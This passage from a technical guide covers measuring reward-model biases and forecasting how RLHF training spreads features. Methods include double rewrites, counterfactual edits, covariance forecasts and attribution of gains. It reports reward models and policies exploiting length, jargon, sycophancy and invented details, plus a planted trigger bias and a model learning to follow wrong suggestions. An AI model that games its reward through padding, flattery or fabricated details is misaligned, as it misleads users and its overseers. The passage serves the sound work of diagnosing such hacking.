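If $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ are the accidental features after the first and second rewrites, an answer that began with the feature contributes

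$$\delta = g(x,1,z) - g(x,0,z) + h(x,\xi_2) - h(x,\xi_1).$$

Under the first assumption, the last two terms have the same average, so they cancel and leave the effect of the feature. The proof also requires bounded rewards and an independent random sample of answers. The estimate's error then shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of answers.

The first assumption rules out rewriting errors that build up with each pass. If the rewriter fixes half of the typos on its first pass and the rest on its second, the second rewrite has fewer typos than the first, and the errors no longer cancel. If the second assumption fails, RATE measures the reward model's sensitivity on cleaned-up text. Suppose extra length adds 0.3 to the reward of a cleanly written answer but only 0.1 to that of an answer full of typos. Both rewrites are clean, so the estimate will be 0.3 even if most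 of the original answers were full of typos.

### Experiments with a known answer

In the vowel experiment, the researchers varied the share of misspelled words. As that share grew, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative, while RATE's estimate stayed near the correct value of zero.

Another experiment replaced the reward model with a classifier that scores how positive a text is. Length should hardly affect this score. The researchers selected film reviews so that long ones were increasingly likely to be positive, until every positive review was long and every negative one short. The naive estimate of length's effect closely followed this artificial correlation. The single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but drifted downwards, and RATE's estimate did not change. A third experiment measured how an actual reward model responds to helpfulness. The true effect was unknown,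 but it should have stayed constant when the researchers made helpful answers more likely to be complex. RATE's estimate stayed much closer to constant than the naive one.

Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to several leading open reward models. The naive estimates for length, complexity and helpfulness were much larger than RATE's, and those for sentiment were smaller. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known length bias of reward models may be mainly a product of naive comparisons. NCSOFT built one of the models to correct biases in an earlier one, FsfairX, including a supposed length bias. By RATE's estimate, FsfairX had less length bias than the naive estimates implied, and NCSOFT's model may have started to penalize complexity.

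Some reward models respond to length, but not all of these favor longer answers. *One Bias After Another* tested five reward models on school mathematics, with concise correct answers averaging 171 words and verbose ones 477. An older model chose a concise correct answer over an incorrect one no more often than chance, but did much better when the correct answer was verbose. Several newer models did worse when the correct answer was verbose. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

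RATE is cheap. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60, or roughly a quarter of a cent per review.

### A rewriter that adds facts

Length is a hard test for the first assumption, because a language model has to add content to make an answer longer. In the earlier example, the reward model adds 0.1 for every 100 words and 0.2 for every fact, so the true effect of 200 extra words is 0.2. Suppose the rewriter adds two facts whenever it lengthens an answer by 200 words, but keeps every fact when it shortens one.

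| Starting answer | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Single-rewrite estimate | RATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short (200 words, 3 facts) | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Long (400 words, 5 facts) | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

RATE's estimate is correct for the short answer but three times too high for the long one, while the single-rewrite estimate is wrong only for the short one. With equal numbers of long and short answers, both methods would give an average of 0.4, twice the true effect. The gap between RATE's ATT of 0.6 and its ATU of 0.2 is a warning sign here, but a gap would also appear if the effect of length on reward really did differ between answers.

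The error is harder to detect if the rewriter also removes two facts whenever it shortens an answer. The rewards for the original, first rewrite and second rewrite are then 0.8, 1.4 and 0.8 for the short answer, and 1.4, 0.8 and 1.4 for the long one. Every estimate is 0.6, and the second rewrite restores the original reward exactly, so you can't tell from the scores that facts account for two thirds of the effect. Rewriting twice removes the effect of changes made in both directions, such as corrected spelling, but not of changes that are made whenever the feature is added and reversed whenever it is removed.

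One of the difficult cases among Reber and colleagues' sample rewrites is an answer explaining why shaking a limb after a stretch feels good. The original scored 0.113, a longer rewrite 0.127 and a shortened version of that rewrite 0.138. Comparing the original with the longer rewrite suggests that length raised the score by 0.013, while RATE, which compares the two rewrites, suggests that length lowered it by 0.011. The final version is shorter but also tidier than the original, which contained a broken link. The choice of method changed the sign of the estimated effect here, though one answer proves little about the average.

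In another case, the rewriter made a list of five hit songs unhelpful by cutting it to a single sentence that named no songs. When it then rewrote this sentence to be helpful, it added a friendly opening but no songs, because they were no longer in the text. The original scored 0.102, the first rewrite 0.059 and the second 0.068. RATE's estimate of the effect of helpfulness is the difference between the two rewrites, 0.009, which is about a fifth of the 0.043 lost in the first rewrite. The double rewrite can therefore badly underestimate sensitivity to features whose removal destroys content.

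### Checking the rewrites

The first check is to read a sample of the rewrites. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes answered a question instead of rewriting it, until they added an instruction not to. A neutral question about folding clothes had no sentiment to reverse, so when they asked for a negative version, GPT-4o produced phrases such as "annoyingly the same size". One of their printed samples kept exactly the same reward through both rewrites, which suggests that the text never changed. Failed rewrites like that pull the estimate towards zero. For length, a developer should also count the words and facts in every version, which would reveal the problem with the rewriter in the example above.

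More specific instructions can prevent some errors. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) recommends telling the rewriter which other features to hold fixed. For instance, holding the number of facts fixed while lengthening an answer gives the effect of the extra words alone, rather than the total effect of writing more.

The developer can use the scores for two more checks. The first is to compare the rewards of the second rewrites with those of the originals. The two distributions should be roughly the same, and a shift means that the rewriter changed something else. Even if they match, the rewriter may have changed something else, as the example with facts shows. The second check is to repeat the artificial correlations from the RATE experiments by selecting answers so that the target feature occurs with some other feature more or less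 often. If the estimate changes with the selection, it includes the effect of the other feature.

A different problem is that models react to almost any change in wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and a language model changed its answer to 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1% of the answers, and the difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% is not by itself evidence of gender bias. On one set of questions, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as paraphrases altered more of the text. Yang and colleagues therefore compare each targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes the same share of the words. When they re-examined an earlier study of gender and writing style this way, only 5 of 120 tests found an effect larger than the paraphrase's.

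They also tested the method on cases where the expected result is obvious. Swapping the patient's gender should change the answer to whether the patient is male, and it did 87% of the time with the smaller of their two models. Making the patient a year older should not change that answer, and it had almost no effect. Someone testing a reward model could likewise insert a plain factual error, which should lower the score, and replace a few words with synonyms, which should not. Paraphrases can change the meaning slightly, so an effect no larger than a paraphrase's may still be real.

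Random score changes caused by wording affect RATE less than they affect a count of changed answers, because RATE averages gains and losses, and random ones tend to cancel. They still make the estimate noisier, and scoring a paraphrase shows how much noise to expect.

The rewriter's own style is another source of error. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) uses rewriters from three companies, because an effect that appears with all three is less likely to come from one model's style. Unlike RATE, it creates each pair by rewriting the original separately into a version with the feature and a version without it. This would have kept the five songs, since the helpful version would come straight from the original list. But if the original already has the feature, a rewriter may return it almost unchanged, typos included, and the pair would then have the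 same flaw as a single rewrite.

Their results also show that sensitivity depends on the prompts. Of seven kinds of formatting, the reward model they studied favoured only bold type across a broad mixture of prompts. On requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists. The prompts in a test should therefore resemble those in the training run under investigation.

### Edits that reverse a preference

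RATE averages over many answers, so it doesn't explain why a reward model preferred one particular answer to another. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, look for edits that would have reversed the choice. For each of 15 attributes, including clarity, correctness, harmlessness and verbosity, GPT-4o finds the relevant words in an answer and then edits around them to make the preferred answer worse or the rejected one better.

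In one example, a user asks for help passing a chemistry exam. The preferred answer advises the student to revise bonding types and practise with a friend. The reward model gives a vaguer version a lower score, but still ranks it above the rejected answer. It ranks a version that suggests copying from a friend below the rejected answer. An edit that reverses the preference, like the second one, is called a counterfactual, and an edit that doesn't is called a semifactual. An attribute's preference flip rate is the share of comparisons in which editing that attribute reverses the preference.

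The method passed one sanity check. Only one of three reward models was trained on a dataset about harmless answers, and on that dataset it reacted most to edits that made preferred answers more harmful or less evasive. The edits also exposed faults. For example, when a user asked about betting on dog fights, adding disrespectful language to the refusal raised its reward.

Flip rates are less suitable for measuring sensitivity, because they also depend on how far apart the two answers' rewards were before the edit. An edit that lowers the preferred answer's reward by 0.5 reverses the preference if that answer led by 0.3, but not if it led by 1.2. A small, consistent effect can therefore cause few flips. When Yang and colleagues changed the gender in short biographies, a model's odds of "professor" over "nurse" shifted consistently, but the edit changed its answer only 0.7 percentage points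 more often than a paraphrase did. Jiang and colleagues also note that an edit that reverses the preference may not exist. They found one for both answers in 80% of comparisons on one dataset and 33% on another.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, set a stricter standard for explaining a single preference. They train a language model to propose features without a fixed list, then test each proposal in both directions. Adding the feature to the lower-scoring answer should raise its reward, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer should lower its reward. On one reward model, 21% of the contrastive explanations passed both tests, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's proposals and 48% of those from the best trained explainer. Since more than half of even the best explainer's proposals failed, a language model's plausible account of why an answer scored well needs to be tested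 with edits before it is accepted.

### Comparing the reward model with people

Sensitivity to a feature is not necessarily a fault, since readers may like the feature too. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues therefore showed the same controlled pairs of answers to reward models and to people. They studied length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and used RATE's double rewrite to produce two versions of an answer, one with the feature exaggerated. Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote determined the human preference.

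For each feature, skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model prefers the exaggerated version, and miscalibration is the share in which it disagrees with the human majority. High skew can reflect a preference that people share. Four reward models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time on average, but people mostly preferred the lists too, and miscalibration was only about 15%, the lowest of the five features. Miscalibration exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness, which the reward models favoured far more often than people did, and averaged 39.4% across all the features.

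Both figures are necessary because a reward model can prefer a feature as often as people do and still disagree with them about individual answers. If each chose the sycophantic version in half of the pairs, independently of the other, their skews would match but they would disagree half the time. For sycophancy, the reward models' skew was close to that of people, but they disagreed with people on about 40% of the pairs. With 100 pairs per feature, that percentage has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Skew also ignores the size of the difference, so it should be reported alongside the average change in reward.

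Three language models used as judges preferred the sycophantic version in roughly 75–85% of pairs, while people preferred it in about 50%. A developer who used one of these models as the gold judge could mistake increased sycophancy for better answers.

The reward models' training data partly explains these biases. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer used a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time, a slight lean that the reward models seem to have amplified. Bharadwaj and colleagues also reduced some of these biases by training on additional counterfactual pairs. The human votes record only preferences, and persuasive mistakes can mislead the people voting.

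### Features that nobody thought to test

All of these tests except RewardExplainer start with a list of suspected features. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy automated the search for new ones. A language model reads answers with their rewards and proposes features that might explain the high scores. The researchers test each feature on rewritten pairs, keep those that the reward model favors and a stronger judge disfavors, and have a language model suggest variations on them. Of the 17 candidates that reached the final test on new prompts, 10 were still favored by the reward model and disfavored by the judge.

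A leading open reward model often gave higher scores to answers with three spaces between words. The search that found this began with one answer containing a typo and went through several variations. Adding invented details about events that never happened also raised the model's scores, by 2.5 points on average, although the judge preferred the version with those details in only 16% of pairs.

### From the reward model to the policy

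Reber and colleagues state that RATE measures a reward model in isolation, and that it is unclear how the model's sensitivity affects the behaviour of a policy trained on it. A policy that never writes triple spaces between words never receives the extra reward for them, so training cannot reinforce them, however strongly the reward model responds. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy make the same point about the biases they discovered, and add that it is hard to predict which biases a policy will find during training. Invented details are a more likely problem, because language models already produce them. To find out whether a feature contributed to an actual gain, the developer has to examine the answers the policy wrote before and after training, for instance by deleting the feature from them and recording the change in reward.

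## Tracing the gain to the features the policy changed

Researchers who compared answers from before and after RLHF looked first at length, which rose in many early runs.

### Comparing answers of equal length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with RLHF on three preference datasets: WebGPT (questions that call for long answers), Stack (technical questions from Stack Exchange), and RLCD (conversations with machine-generated preferences). They grouped answers from before and after training by length, in bins 20 tokens wide. Within each bin they subtracted the old policy's average reward from the new policy's, then averaged these differences, giving more weight to bins with more answers. The result is the part of the reward gain that remains when old and new answers have the same length.

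| Dataset | Average length before and after, in tokens | Share of gain left at equal length | Win rate after ordinary RLHF | Win rate after training on length alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 to 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 to 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 to 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the reward gain disappeared among answers of equal length. More of the gain remained on Stack, probably because the starting policy's answers were already close to the length limit, so the policy had little room to increase reward by writing more.

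The WebGPT figure is not very reliable, because the old and new policies seldom gave answers of the same length. A stronger KL penalty kept the lengths closer together, and 15% of a much smaller gain then remained when answers of similar length were compared. Comparing within length bins may also understate how much the new policy improved. A 160-token answer is long for the old WebGPT policy and short for the new one, so it is probably among the old policy's most thorough answers and the new policy's least thorough.

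The last column of the table comes from a second experiment, in which Singhal and colleagues threw the reward model away. They trained the policy on the reward

$$1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}}{L} - 1\right|,$$

which is highest when an answer has exactly $L$ tokens. Language-model judges then compared the trained policies' answers with the starting policy's. A reward that ignored everything except length did about as well as a reward model trained on thousands of preferences.

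Length alone cannot explain the judges' preferences. The judges preferred the longest of eight answers from the starting policy only 48% of the time on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, although these answers were longer than those from the policy trained on length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged that policy from repeating itself, so it had to add description to make its answers longer. Some of the gain from longer answers may therefore have come from the added content.

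A later experiment shows that a policy can improve without writing longer answers. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained Qwen3-8B, a newer open model. Ordinary RLHF raised its score on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard from 77.2 to 90.6 and doubled its average answer length from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. When the researchers multiplied each reward by a factor that shrinks as an answer gets longer relative to others for the same prompt, the score reached 92.8 and answers averaged 1,178 tokens. The share of a gain that came through length in one run therefore doesn't reliably predict how much a policy would gain under a reward that discourages length.

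### How an update spreads a feature

Length bins can only explain a run that has already finished. A more general method starts from how training changes the probability of each answer.

Write $\omega(y)$ for the factor by which an update multiplies the probability of answer $y$, so that an answer whose probability doubles has $\omega = 2$. The average of a feature $f$ after the update equals the average of $\omega f$ over answers from before it. Since $\omega$ itself averages 1, the change is

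$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[f] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\omega f] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\omega]\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[f] = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, f).$$

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, point out that this is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. It is exact, but it requires the policy from after the update, so forecasting requires an approximation. If a small update multiplies each answer's probability by roughly $e^{\eta r}$ and then rescales, $\omega$ is about $1 + \eta(r - \bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward for the prompt. The feature's average then changes by about $\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(f, r)$, which is the approximation used earlier to explain how bold type can spread along with headings.

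Now suppose a developer replaces the reward model partway through training, and write $\Delta r$ for an answer's new reward minus its old one. Subtracting the movement under the old reward from the movement under the new one gives the effect of the replacement:

$$\Delta s_f \approx \kappa\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_x(f, \Delta r)\big].$$

Here $\Delta s_f$ is the change in the average amount of the feature, and $\kappa$ reflects the learning rate and the number of steps. The covariance is taken over different answers to the same prompt $x$, because training can change the answers but not the prompts.

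Four invented answers to one prompt, all equally likely, show how the rule works.

| Answer | Headings | Words | Closing summary | $\Delta r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 | No | 0.0 |
| B | 4 | 100 | No | 0.4 |
| C | 0 | 300 | No | 0.2 |
| D | 4 | 300 | Yes | 0.6 |

The averages are 2 headings and a $\Delta r$ of 0.3. The covariance for headings is therefore

$$\frac{(-2)(-0.3) + (2)(0.1) + (-2)(-0.1) + (2)(0.3)}{4} = 0.4.$$

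With $\kappa = 1$, the policy would write 0.4 more headings and 10 more words per answer under the new reward than under the old one, and the share of answers with a summary would rise by 7.5 percentage points. Multiplying each probability by $e^{\Delta r}$ and rescaling gives 0.395 headings, 10 words and 7.9 points, so the approximation is good for a change this small.

Summaries become more common only because answer D, which includes one, gains 0.4 for its headings and 0.2 for its length. The new reward model adds no reward for the summary itself.

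### Strong preferences that hardly matter

For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, the covariance takes a simple form. If a share $p$ of the answers have it,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(f, r) = p(1-p)\,(\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}).$$

Suppose 3% of answers contain a list of external resources and score two points higher than the rest, while 39% end with a summary and score 0.3 points higher than the rest. The covariance with reward is 0.058 for the resource lists and 0.071 for the summaries. The summaries would spread faster at first, although their advantage in reward is less than a sixth as large.

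The difference in parentheses is the naive comparison. It is a misleading measure of what a reward model responds to, but it is the right quantity for forecasting which features will spread, because training also reinforces whole answers without isolating the part that earned the reward. This holds as long as the answers come from the current policy and are compared within each prompt. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) similarly concludes that when users hold false beliefs, the average reward gap between agreeing with them and correcting them determines which behaviour training amplifies.

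A feature can spread this way even when the reward has no flaws. Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each question came with a suggestion such as "Another person suggested D." When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the test. It did not learn to follow them when they were right 25% of the time or less. Deleting or rewriting text would not reveal a reward for agreement, because the reward depended only on correctness.

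A large bias in the reward model can also have little effect on the policy. In *Behavioral Canaries* (2026), researchers planted a preference for certain answers when the source document contained a trigger. They measured a bias of about 0.5 in the reward model but an effect of only about 0.1 in the trained policy. The effect also depends on how easily the policy can produce the feature. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that one formatting shortcut took about 140 steps to spread from 20% to 30% of answers, however large its bonus.

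The same reward model can also train one policy quickly and another slowly, because it scores different answers from each. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training must be slow if the reward hardly varies among the answers a policy is likely to give, even if the reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly. A sensitivity measured on one policy's answers therefore needs checking before it is applied to another policy.

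### The price of a feature

*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* compares the covariance rule with a forecast based on sensitivity. Wang and colleagues call a feature's sensitivity its price and measure it by deletion:

$$p_k = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - r(x,y^{-k})\big],$$

where $y^{-k}$ is answer $y$ with feature $k$ removed and every other character kept. A program makes the deletion, so it can't slip in new facts or correct spelling as a language model might in RATE's double rewrites. The method only works for features that a program can cut out cleanly. Length has no deletion price, because there is no way to remove it and keep the rest of the text.

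The researchers measured how the reward was affected by headers and bold type (counted together), list markers, closing summaries, and lists of external resources. Their policies' answers had about 16 header or bold elements and 15 list markers each. In 18,537 answers that contained both of these features, deleting the headers and bold type lowered the reward by 0.174 standard deviations, and deleting the list markers lowered it by 0.028. Deleting both lowered it by 0.485, 2.4 times the sum of the separate losses.

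Taking the plain text as zero makes the interaction easier to see:

| Formatting in the answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| List markers only | 0.311 | −0.097 | 0.408 |
| Headers and bold type only | 0.457 | 0.172 | 0.285 |
| Both | 0.485 | 0.216 | 0.269 |

List markers add 0.311 to the reward of a plain-text answer, but only 0.028 to that of an answer that already has headers and bold type. A developer who deleted only the list markers from the formatted answer would conclude that they hardly mattered, although list markers alone, or headers and bold type alone, produce most of the gain that they produce together. The difference between the two effects, −0.283, is called the interaction in mediation analysis.

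Removing the headers and bold type alone increases rent, because it lowers the gold reward by more than the proxy, but removing all the formatting reduces rent. Whether headers look spurious therefore depends on what else the editing program removes. Part of this dependence may come from the editing itself, because when the program deleted all the formatting, it also joined the lines of a list into one paragraph. It did not do this when it deleted only one kind of formatting.

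To turn prices into a forecast, Wang and colleagues multiply each change in price by the covariance between features:

$$\Delta s \approx \kappa\,\Sigma\,\Delta p,$$

where $\Sigma$ contains the covariances of all pairs of features and $\Delta p$ is the list of price changes per unit. In the example with four answers, deleting the headings from B or D would show that the price of a heading rose by 0.1. The variance of the number of headings is 4, so the forecast is 0.4 more headings, the same as before. But headings are equally common in the long and short answers, so this method predicts no change in length. It misses the 10 extra words because the added reward for long answers is not part of the price of headings.

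### Fifty-four runs with planted price changes

To test both forecasts, the researchers needed reward models that differed by known amounts in how much they rewarded a feature. They retrained the original reward model on its 3,000 preference pairs plus about 3,000 pairs in which a program had deleted a feature or a random sentence. If the original reward model scored the two answers $\Delta$ points apart, the training label was the probability $\sigma(\Delta)$. To increase the reward for a feature by $\delta$, they changed the label on that feature's pairs to $\sigma(\Delta + \delta)$.

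One model was retrained as a control on the same pairs with their original labels, so the reward it gives each feature should have stayed the same. Comparing the other retrained models with this control rather than with the original model removes any side effects of retraining.

Eight treated models raised or lowered the reward for each of four features, in different combinations. Testing every combination would have taken 16 models. Eight were enough because the levels of three features determined the level of the fourth. This standard design, called a fractional factorial, still separates the four main effects, but it can't separate some of the interactions from each other.

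The starting policies were six 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen models that had already gone through 600 steps of RLHF. Wang and colleagues trained each for 200 more steps, once with the placebo reward model and once with each of the eight treated ones, for a total of 54 runs. Before the first run, they sampled 16 answers to each of 200 prompts from every starting policy, scored the answers with all the reward models and fixed their forecasts.

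In two of the eight treated settings, answers grew until 30% or 48% of them hit the length limit. The plan excluded such cases from the main analysis. In the other six, both methods correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes whose forecast had the same sign for every starting policy. They differed in how well they predicted the sizes:

| Feature | Share of the change that covariance explains | Share that prices explain |
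|---|---|---|
| Headers and bold type | 71% | 87% |
| List markers | 91% | 66% |
| Length | 84% | 7% |
| All three | 82% | 50% |

On this measure, 100% means a perfect forecast and 0% means a forecast no better than predicting no change. The researchers fitted $\kappa$ separately for each feature after the runs, so the percentages measure how well each method predicted the pattern of changes across reward models and policies, not the absolute size of those changes.

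Length accounts for most of the difference between the methods. When one treated model lowered the reward for headers, list markers and summaries, the forecast based on per-feature rewards was for shorter answers, but answers got longer by 1.28 standard deviations. Wang and colleagues explain that the reward for long answers had also changed in ways that the listed features did not cover. For instance, retraining changed how much reward the models gave for an ordinary sentence. Adding this change to the forecast raised the share it explained from 50% to 73%, although any extra fitted term would have raised it a little. The covariance rule needs no such additions, because $\Delta r$ already contains every difference between the two reward models.

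For features that a program can delete, the measured effect of deletion on reward is still informative. When the researchers left out length and fitted one $\kappa$ for the four features measured this way, these effects explained more of the change than covariance did (69% against 38%). The researchers had not planned this analysis, and the two methods were close when each feature had its own $\kappa$.

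The researchers also tried three real replacements for the reward model, trained on 20,000 or 80,000 preference pairs instead of 3,000. This time they kept the values of $\kappa$ from the earlier runs, which made the test stricter because nobody could adjust the forecast afterwards. The covariance rule explained 66% of the change in headers, list markers and length. Twenty-one runs with another training algorithm, GRPO, gave similar results. All of these policies were small and came from one model family, so $\kappa$ may not carry over to other systems.

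### A forecast that reversed after 30 steps

The covariance rule applies to any property of an answer, including its rent. If answers with high rent gain the most from a change of reward model, average rent should rise. Wang and colleagues used this rule to rank the six treated settings from the largest expected increase in rent to the largest expected decrease.

After 20 to 30 steps, the forecast ranking almost matched the observed one, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94 (1 means the same order and −1 the reverse). By steps 160 to 200, the correlation was −0.77. The observed ranking had largely reversed, so a 30-step trial run would have misled the developer as badly as the forecast.

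One reward model, for example, gave less reward for headers and more for list markers. Compared with the placebo, it reduced rent the most at first, by 0.029 standard deviations, but had increased it the most by the end, by 0.232. The early differences between settings were tiny compared with the later ones, and nearly all of the later change came from the gold reward.

The ranking reversed again when the researchers gave all the reward models the same initial spread of rewards. Without this control, a difference in spread might have explained the reversal, since a wider spread acts like a higher learning rate. The ranking also reversed with GRPO.

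Their exploratory analyses suggest a different explanation. Late in training, rent was highest in the runs whose policies had moved furthest from the starting point. Policies moved furthest when the reward model gave less reward for headers, and the number of headers fell two to three times as much as forecast. The evidence is mixed, though. In a follow-up that raised and lowered the reward for formatting by equal amounts, policies again moved further when the reward was lowered, but gold reward did not fall with distance from the starting point.

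Forecasts of this kind eventually go out of date because the covariance depends on the policy's current answers. If a feature spreads from 10% to 50% of answers, $p(1-p)$ rises from 0.09 to 0.25, so the incentive nearly triples even if the gap in reward stays the same. At 95%, $p(1-p)$ falls below 0.05. Wang and colleagues saw larger shifts when they recomputed the covariance after 400 steps with the lower reward for formatting. The incentive to remove formatting had doubled under a strong KL penalty, but under a weaker one it had become an incentive to add formatting, which they could not explain.

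The three real replacement reward models did not show the reversal. The researchers correctly predicted that all three would reduce rent and which would reduce it most and least, and the order was the same after 200 steps. None of the three lowered the reward for headers, which fits the exploratory explanation. Their effects on rent were also larger from the start, so later changes may have been less likely to overturn the order. Three reward models are too few to decide between these explanations.

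Rent is also easier to predict than quality. The rule was applied to 13 earlier attempts to reduce rent, including audits and length penalties, whose results were already known. After 100 steps, the correlation with the observed ranking was 0.97 for rent but only 0.40 for gold reward. Rent can fall because the proxy reward fell, even if the answers did not improve.

### Finishing, reliability and reach

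A similar question arises when training rewards only a correct final answer, as it often does in mathematics. There is no learned reward model to exploit, but different changes in behaviour can still raise accuracy. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compares 20 released models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the models they started from. All of them write out their reasoning before they answer, and they score nothing if they reach the token limit first.

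Accuracy under a limit is the share of attempts that finish multiplied by the share of finished attempts that are correct. Write $F$ for the part of a gain that comes from finishing and $P$ for the part that comes from reliability, meaning being right once finished:

$$F = (\text{fin}_1 - \text{fin}_0)\,\text{rel}_1, \qquad P = \text{fin}_0\,(\text{rel}_1 - \text{rel}_0),$$

where 0 is the old model and 1 the new one. Suppose the old model finishes 60% of its attempts and gets half of those right, while the new one finishes 90% and gets 60% of those right. Accuracy rises from 30% to 54%. Finishing accounts for 18 points of the gain and reliability for 6. If the 3 points of interaction went to reliability instead, the split would be 15 and 9.

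Yang also separately measures reach, the ability to solve problems the old model couldn't, using problems on which the old model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong. Since a model can fail eight times by bad luck on a problem it is able to solve, Yang subtracts the old model's score on problems that the new model got wrong eight times.

With limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change in accuracy. Most of this change did not come from new ability. On problems where the new models had done better at the 4,000-token limit, the old models' accuracy rose from 44% to 80% when they had 64,000 tokens, which is higher than the new models' 68% at the 4,000-token limit. The gain is useful to someone who has to keep answers short, but someone without that constraint could have let the old model run longer.

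For 16 of the 20 models, the limit in training was generous enough that the old model nearly always finished. Reliability on physics problems rose in all 16, by an average of 3.2 percentage points, while the rate of finishing rose by only 0.2 points. Some of the gain in reliability was superficial. In a sample of 40 problems where the new model did better, 12 of its answers differed from the old model's only in form or in how the program graded them.

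Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of the four problem sets. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the new model had solved and judged that 5 showed a real difference in physics. The figure for reach is low partly because the definition excludes problems that the old model never got right but on which it failed to finish some attempts. Counting those problems would raise one model's reach to 6.7 points. The results come from fairly small models, and Yang acknowledges that training at a much larger scale may add more.

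### Choosing an attribution

The choice of method depends mainly on whether the run has already happened and on whether an editor can remove the suspected feature.

1. **Before a run,** use the covariance rule. Sample about 16 answers to each of a few hundred prompts from the current policy and score them with the old and new reward models, on the scales that training will use. Compute the covariance of $\Delta r$ with each behaviour of interest and with a gold reward. The signs forecast the directions, and an earlier change of reward model in the same system can supply $\kappa$ for the sizes. For GRPO, first divide each reward by its standard deviation among answers to the same prompt.
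2. **During a long run,** repeat the calculation at checkpoints, especially if the new reward model gives less for a feature that the policy uses heavily.
3. **After a run,** count the features in old and new answers to the same prompts, and set aside those whose amount and placement have hardly changed.
4. **If a program can remove the feature,** delete it from the old and new answers and compare the losses in reward. Delete related features both separately and together, as with headers and list markers.
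5. **If the feature is length or tone,** rewrite the answers in both directions. Length bins are a cheap first look, but only where the old and new policies often write answers of the same length.
6. **If a feature spread but has no price,** look for rewarded features in the same answers. Training against the feature itself would treat a symptom.
7. **If the score is accuracy under a token limit,** compare how often the two models finish, at a limit no lower than the one used in training. Below it, a model that learned to reason at length will look worse than it is.

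## Looking inside the reward model

Rewriting and deletion tests need only the reward model's scores. A developer who also has the model's weights can trace how it computes those scores, which can suggest features that nobody thought to test. The developer can also alter one step of the computation while keeping the text the same.

### A score as a sum of contributions

A reward model splits its input into tokens and keeps a list of numbers, called a state, for each token. In a typical model with 8 billion parameters, each state has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both blocks add their output to the state, so the final state is the starting state plus the outputs of all the blocks.

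The score depends only on the final state of the last token. Write $h$ for that state, $w$ for a fixed list of weights of the same length, and $b$ for a constant. Then

$$r = w^\top h + b,$$

which means multiplying each number in the state by its weight and adding up the results. If $h_0$ is the last token's starting state, and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are the outputs that the attention block and the MLP of layer $\ell$ add to it, the score becomes

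$$r = w^\top h_0 + \sum_{\ell}\big(w^\top a_\ell + w^\top m_\ell\big) + b.$$

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) builds a set of interpretability tools around this equation. Each term is one component's contribution to the score. If a preferred answer scores three points higher than a rejected one, and the last MLP adds two more points to the preferred answer's score than to the rejected one's, that MLP accounts for two of the three points.

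The equation is somewhat idealized because most reward models rescale the final state before applying the weights, and the scale depends on all the components together. Nadaf leaves this rescaling out of the contributions.

A single MLP can respond to many unrelated things, so its contribution is hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that approximates a state as a sum of features, only a few of which are active on any one input. People or language models then name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. If $f_i$ is the activity of feature $i$, $d_i$ is its direction and $c$ is a constant vector, then $h \approx \sum_i f_i d_i + c$, and

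$$r \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w^\top d_i) + w^\top c + b.$$

The number $\omega_i = w^\top d_i$ is the reward per unit of feature $i$, and it is the same for every answer. Averaging the equation over the old policy's answers and over the new policy's answers, then subtracting, gives an itemized account of a reward gain:

$$\Delta \bar r \approx \sum_i \omega_i\,\Delta \bar f_i.$$

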